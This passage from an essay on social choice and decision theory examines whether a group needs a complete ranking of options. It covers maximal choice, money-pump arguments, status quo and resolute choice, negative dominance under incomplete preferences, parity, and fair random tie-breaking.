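where P₀, …, Pₙ are any distributions in the original set. In the example, one expert may think high sensitivity is impossible, while another would be certain of low sensitivity after learning that it isn't high. Together they produce a distribution in which low sensitivity is certain. G's worst case today is then 0, so F ranks higher both today and tomorrow.

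This repair can override unanimous preferences. Suppose a policy H pays 10 only if sensitivity is low. All the experts prefer G to H, because G has a two-thirds chance of paying 10 and H has a one-third chance. But with the enlarged set, H's worst case is 1.1 and G's is 0, so the group ranks H above G. Bastianello and colleagues regard this as a proper response to the greater uncertainty, but it defeats the purpose of a completion.

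The repaired ranking also depends on what the group expects to learn. If the experts were going to find out whether sensitivity is low, the original set would need no additions and G would stay ahead of F. A group could avoid all these reversals by using one expert's probabilities and updating them, but Bastianello and colleagues note that there seems to be no objective way to pick the best expert. If the group can bind itself to today's choice, it can keep the original set and carry out G, accepting that it may later wish it had chosen F.

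## Whether a group needs a complete ranking

Any method of completing a group's ranking adds judgements that its members do not share. The group could instead leave the ranking incomplete and use it to choose.

### Choosing without a best option

The simplest argument for completing a ranking is that a group has to choose something. Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, calls this "decisional inescapability", meaning that a choice may be due before anyone has finished judging the options. Sen answers that a maximal option is good enough. An option is maximal if no other option is better than it, and best if it is at least as good as every other. In the four-option election, a, b and c are maximal under the Pareto relation, but none of them is best.

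A finite menu contains a maximal option if strict preferences don't form a cycle, because we can keep moving to a better option until none is left.

*A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (Bradley, 2015) proposes another rule, Strong Maximality, and proves that it always selects something exactly when preferences are Suzumura-consistent. Preferences have a completion under the same condition, so a group whose ranking could be completed can use Strong Maximality to choose without completing it.

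An incomplete ranking may even settle the most urgent questions. Sen points out that Adam Smith, Condorcet and Mary Wollstonecraft all argued for abolishing slavery without first having to agree on what a perfectly just society would be like. Smith would probably have given markets a larger role in such a society than Wollstonecraft would have.

But Sen also accepts that reasoning alone cannot determine which maximal option to choose. This matters more for a group than for one person. Someone who can't rank two careers may pick either without wronging anyone. In the election, a, b and c are each a different voter's favourite, so whoever picks can choose their own favourite. The group therefore needs a fair way to pick, though not necessarily a full ranking.

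Sometimes a group can also postpone the choice. In *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues ran two experiments with real goods in which some people had to choose and others could defer at a small cost. Those who could defer generally chose more consistently. The experiments studied individuals, not committees, but the result suggests that forcing people to choose when their preferences are incomplete can produce choices that reflect no stable preference.

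### Acceptable choices that end badly

Another argument for completing a group's ranking is that choices that are acceptable individually can lead to a bad result together. If a group gives up c for a, and then a for d, neither swap contradicts a unanimous preference, but the group ends up with d, which everyone ranks below c.

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) uses sequences like this to argue for completeness. *There are no coherence theorems*, an essay about claims made in AI safety, replies that such arguments are not theorems because they need a substantive assumption that may well be false. Here the assumption is that a group holding a may accept d even though it has already given up c.

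A group could reject that assumption by never accepting an option that is worse than one it has turned down. In a series of optional swaps, it can always follow this rule:

- If the new offer is better than what the group holds, it can accept. An earlier option that was better than the new offer would, by transitivity, also be better than what the group holds, and the rule has already prevented that.
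- If the new offer is not better, the group can refuse.

The drawback is that choices depend on history. Suppose c is no longer available when someone offers the group d in exchange for a. Voters 2 and 3 both prefer d, but the group must refuse because of the earlier offer of c. A group with the same ballots could accept d if it had never been offered c. In effect, the first group ranks a above d because of the order in which it received the offers.

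Mandler (2005), in *Incomplete preferences and rational intransitivity of choice*, defends keeping the status quo unless something is strictly better, a policy that needs no memory. Every swap is an improvement, so by transitivity the group can never end up with something worse than it started with. Its choices may still look odd, because it refuses to swap a for c or d, or either of them for a, but it swaps d for c. If we took refusals in both directions as a tie, we would get the same intransitive indifference as under the Pareto extension rule.

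People often stick with what they have. Mandler (2004), in *Status quo maintenance reconsidered*, notes that behavioural economists usually explain this by assuming that a person's preferences change with what they own, which makes it impossible to judge whether a decision leaves the person better off. Fixed but incomplete preferences explain the same behaviour without this problem. *Choices without preferences* (2025) extends the idea to other apparent mistakes, such as the sunk cost effect, where people stay with a project because of what they have already spent.

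For a group, however, the status quo usually benefits somebody. If the election's three voters start with a, b or c, they keep it, and if they start with d, they can move only to c. A voter whose favourite is already in place can block every change and has no reason to compromise.

A third policy, known as resolute choice, is to make a plan and stick to it. The group chooses a maximal option from everything it could end up with. It could plan to keep c, or to swap c for a and then stop. Gustafsson's book has a chapter against this policy. The usual objection is that a plan may require people to do something they will prefer not to do when the time comes. This is a serious problem for a group with cyclic preferences, which would have to refuse a swap that it strictly prefers. It is less serious here, because a group that holds a and refuses d isn't acting against any preference that all its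 members share.

Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, also grant that money pumps against incomplete preferences need more assumptions than the best ones against cyclic preferences. Planning to avoid a money pump is difficult in practice because the group has to foresee the offers, and later members may not feel bound by what earlier ones decided.

A group that uses a completion needs no memory, foresight or privileged starting point. This is an advantage when the group makes many connected decisions, but not when it makes only one.

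### Gaps and gambles

Incomplete preferences also conflict with some attractive principles about risk. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (Lederman 2023) studies negative dominance, the principle that one lottery can be better than another only if some possible outcome of the first is better than some possible outcome of the second. This principle is uncontroversial when preferences are complete.

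Lederman gives the example of a consumer who likes apples and oranges but has no settled rate for exchanging them. One trade would gain the consumer four apples and lose two oranges, and another would gain four oranges and lose two apples. The consumer cannot rank either trade against no change. But a coin toss between the two trades yields an average gain of one apple and one orange, so it seems better than no change. Negative dominance forbids this preference because neither possible outcome of the toss is better than no change.

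Independence leads to the same preference, so the use of averages is not to blame. This assumes only that the consumer is neutral about risk when a gamble involves a single fruit.

1. A coin toss between gaining and losing four apples is as good as no change, and so is the same gamble with oranges.
2. By independence, a coin toss between these two gambles is also as good as no change. It gives equal chances of (4, 0), (−4, 0), (0, 4) and (0, −4).
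3. Improve (−4, 0) to (−4, 4), and (0, −4) to (4, −4). By independence, the lottery is now better than no change.
4. Two of its outcomes are now (4, 0) and (4, −4), which together are as good as (4, −2) for certain. The other two, (0, 4) and (−4, 4), are as good as (−2, 4). By independence, a coin toss between (4, −2) and (−2, 4) is therefore better than no change.

So anyone whose preferences have gaps of this kind must give up either independence or negative dominance. Lederman shows that we can consistently keep negative dominance if we value a lottery at its average only when all its outcomes are ranked against one another. A coin toss between (4, 4) and (−2, −2) is then better than no change, but the toss between (4, −2) and (−2, 4) is not, although both average (1, 1).

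The example is much less puzzling if we apply it to a group. Let the first number be Ann's gain in utility and the second Bob's. Each expects to gain 1 from the coin toss, so both want it, and they agree on the odds. Yet neither outcome is unanimously better than no change, since one of them will lose. The Pareto relation between lotteries therefore violates negative dominance, but the group has made no mistake, because it has considered each member's prospects as well as its own ranking of the outcomes.

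Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024), in *Share the Sugar*, construct a related conflict from gaps in the ranking of individual lives. Suppose an artist's life and a banker's life are incomparable, and remain so if we improve the artist's slightly. A coin toss decides how two people live:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | the first is an artist, the second a banker | the first is a banker, the second an artist |
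| Lottery 2 | both are artists, with slightly better lives | both are bankers |

Each person has an even chance of each career under either lottery, but the artist's life is better under lottery 2. Lottery 2 therefore gives both people better prospects. But every outcome of lottery 2 is incomparable with every outcome of lottery 1, so by negative dominance lottery 2 cannot be better than lottery 1.

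Tarsney and colleagues present this as an argument for completeness. They add that someone who wants to keep the gaps in the ranking should probably reject negative dominance, and they suggest a weaker replacement, which requires only that, on every admissible completion, some outcome of the better lottery is better than some outcome of the other. In their example, two improved artists are better than one artist and one banker if a completion ranks the artist's life at least as high as the banker's. Two bankers are better if it ranks the banker's life higher, so Lottery 2 meets this requirement either way. Ann and Bob's coin toss also meets it if we complete their ranking with weights. The outcome (4, −2) is better than no change if Ann has more than a third of the weight, and (−2, 4) is better if she has less than two thirds, so at least one is always better.

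Completeness would not remove every conflict of this kind. Tarsney and colleagues describe a lottery with infinitely many possible outcomes, in which each person's welfare is either 1 or −1. Each outcome includes everyone from the one before, all of whom have 1, plus a group of newcomers, who have −1 and outnumber the others by one. The outcomes have probabilities of 1/3, 2/9, 4/27 and so on, so anyone who exists has a one-third chance of having −1 and a two-thirds chance of having 1. A second lottery reverses all the signs, so everyone has worse prospects but the total is certain to be positive. Negative dominance and respect for individual prospects then conflict, even if we rank all outcomes by total welfare.

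Francis and Gustafsson reject negative dominance. They imagine a choice between a job with a salary of $160,000 and 35 days of holiday, and a coin toss between two other packages, $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days. The toss averages $150,000 and 30 days. Someone who values both money and holidays linearly should prefer the first job, even if they cannot rank it against either of the other packages. Francis and Gustafsson think that negative dominance gives too much importance to the overall ranking of outcomes and too little to the features that make them good. This seems right for groups as well, where members' gains and losses correspond to salary and holidays. The conflict is therefore a weak reason for a group to complete its ranking.

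### What completing can conceal

A complete ranking requires that if x is not better than y, then y is at least as good as x. Sen argues that anyone who insists on this must give a reason, and that its usefulness for making decisions isn't one. When a group has finished deliberating and found neither option at least as good as the other, it has answered every question about the pair. The gap in its ranking is its considered judgement, and completing the ranking would replace that judgement with a different one. If the gap is only tentative, completing the ranking may end the inquiry too early.

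In the election, 31 rankings complete the Pareto relation, but only three match a voter's own ranking. A completion may include a comparison that no voter accepts. For example, layering ties a, b and c, although no voter considers any two options equally good.

A complete ranking can also make a group look more united than it is. Borda's count ranks the options c, b, a, d. Everyone agrees that c is better than d, but c over b, b over a and a over d have only one supporter each. Someone who sees only the ranking cannot tell which comparisons are unanimous. If the options are budgets, the losing members may find that a calculation has settled a dispute they expected to argue about. Sen wants public discussion to resolve such differences as far as it can, and gives special standing to the comparisons on which people then agree. A group that completes its ranking can preserve that standing by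 publishing the unanimous comparisons alongside it.

Leaving a gap in the ranking can also conceal a conflict, especially if the status quo then wins by default. Openness is therefore a reason to show where the gaps were, but not always to keep them.

### Ignorance, vagueness or parity

Whether a completion misrepresents the options depends on why they were unranked. In a Pareto relation, two options are usually unranked because the members disagree about them. But philosophers offer several explanations for cases where the members themselves cannot rank two options, or where the group is trying to judge which is truly better.

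Some think that if two options are unranked, either one is better or they are equal, and we don't know which. On this view, a completion is an estimate, which can be right or wrong. The group should look for more evidence, use a method that is likely to find the correct order, and revise the result when it learns more.

Others, such as John Broome, think that "better" is vague, so many complete rankings are admissible and none is determinately correct. Choosing one resembles setting the age of adulthood at eighteen. Legislators could have chosen a slightly different age without making a mistake, but the same age needs to apply to everyone. On this view, a group may adopt any admissible ranking, as long as it does not switch to another whenever that is convenient. *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* argues that the difference between incomplete and indeterminate preferences is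 also crucial to the money-pump argument for transitivity.

Chang (1997), in *Incomparability and Practical Reason*, denies that any bearers of value are incomparable and argues that we can compare them in more ways than people usually suppose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy follows Chang in calling two items "incomparable" only when no positive relation, such as "better than", holds between them. Parity is a positive relation distinct from "better than" and "equally good", so if two careers are on a par, any completion misdescribes them, even one that ties them. The group can still use a completion as a rule for choosing, as long as it doesn't claim to have discovered which option is better.

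None of these views makes rational choice impossible. In *Small amendment arguments*, van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) study the small-improvement argument and two variants, and conclude that these arguments need not reveal any problem for rational choice.

### Acting only on shared comparisons

A group that accepts many completions could act only on the comparisons that all of them contain. This avoids choosing one completion arbitrarily, but it may not fill any gaps. If the group admits every completion, the intersection theorem implies that the shared comparisons are exactly its original relation.

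Even two completions, such as a, b, c, d and c, d, b, a in the election, can restore every gap. The group gains something only if it has a reason to exclude some completions, as it does when it limits how unequal its members' weights may be.

Suppose the members accept four methods but cannot agree on which to use:

| Method | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Kemeny's rule | b, c, d, a |
| Borda's count | c, b, a, d |
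| Average position | c, then a and b tied, then d |
| Layering | a, b and c tied, then d |

All four methods rank b and c above d. They also rank b and c at least as high as a, and some of them rank each strictly higher. The group can therefore eliminate a without choosing a method, by ranking one option above another whenever every method ranks it at least as high and at least one ranks it higher. Only b and c are then maximal.

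This result depends on which methods are on the list. Ranked pairs can give the ranking a, b, c, d, depending on the order in which the group considers equal margins. If the group adds that ranking to its list, a becomes maximal again. So the members need to agree on the list before they see the results, and they still need a way to choose between the remaining options.

### A fair way to break ties

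A group can justify a tie-break without claiming that it identifies the better option. The group should choose the method before anyone knows whom it will favour. Otherwise, voter 1 could propose alphabetical order because it puts option a first. The method should also treat members alike and be public, so that they can check that the group followed it.

A group's procedure should treat its members alike as well as its options. In the library committee example, 99 of 100 members think site E is the best and one thinks it is the worst. Everyone prefers A to the remaining three sites, so A and E are the maximal options. If the committee picks one of the two at random, the single dissenter has as much influence as the other 99 members combined. If it instead draws one member's ballot at random and follows it, E has a 99% chance of winning.

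When a group expects to make several connected choices, it can draw one ballot and use it for all of them, drawing more ballots to break any ties in the first. The result is a completion of the Pareto relation, so the choices cannot lead from c to d. However, one member's preferences then decide every disputed pair, although each member's ballot had the same chance of being drawn.

Drawing a new ballot for each choice spreads this power but brings back the problem with sequences. If the election's three voters start with c, they have a one-third chance of swapping it for a, and then a two-thirds chance of swapping a for d, so they end up with d two times in nine. They can prevent this by combining the draws with the rule against accepting anything worse than an option they have already turned down.
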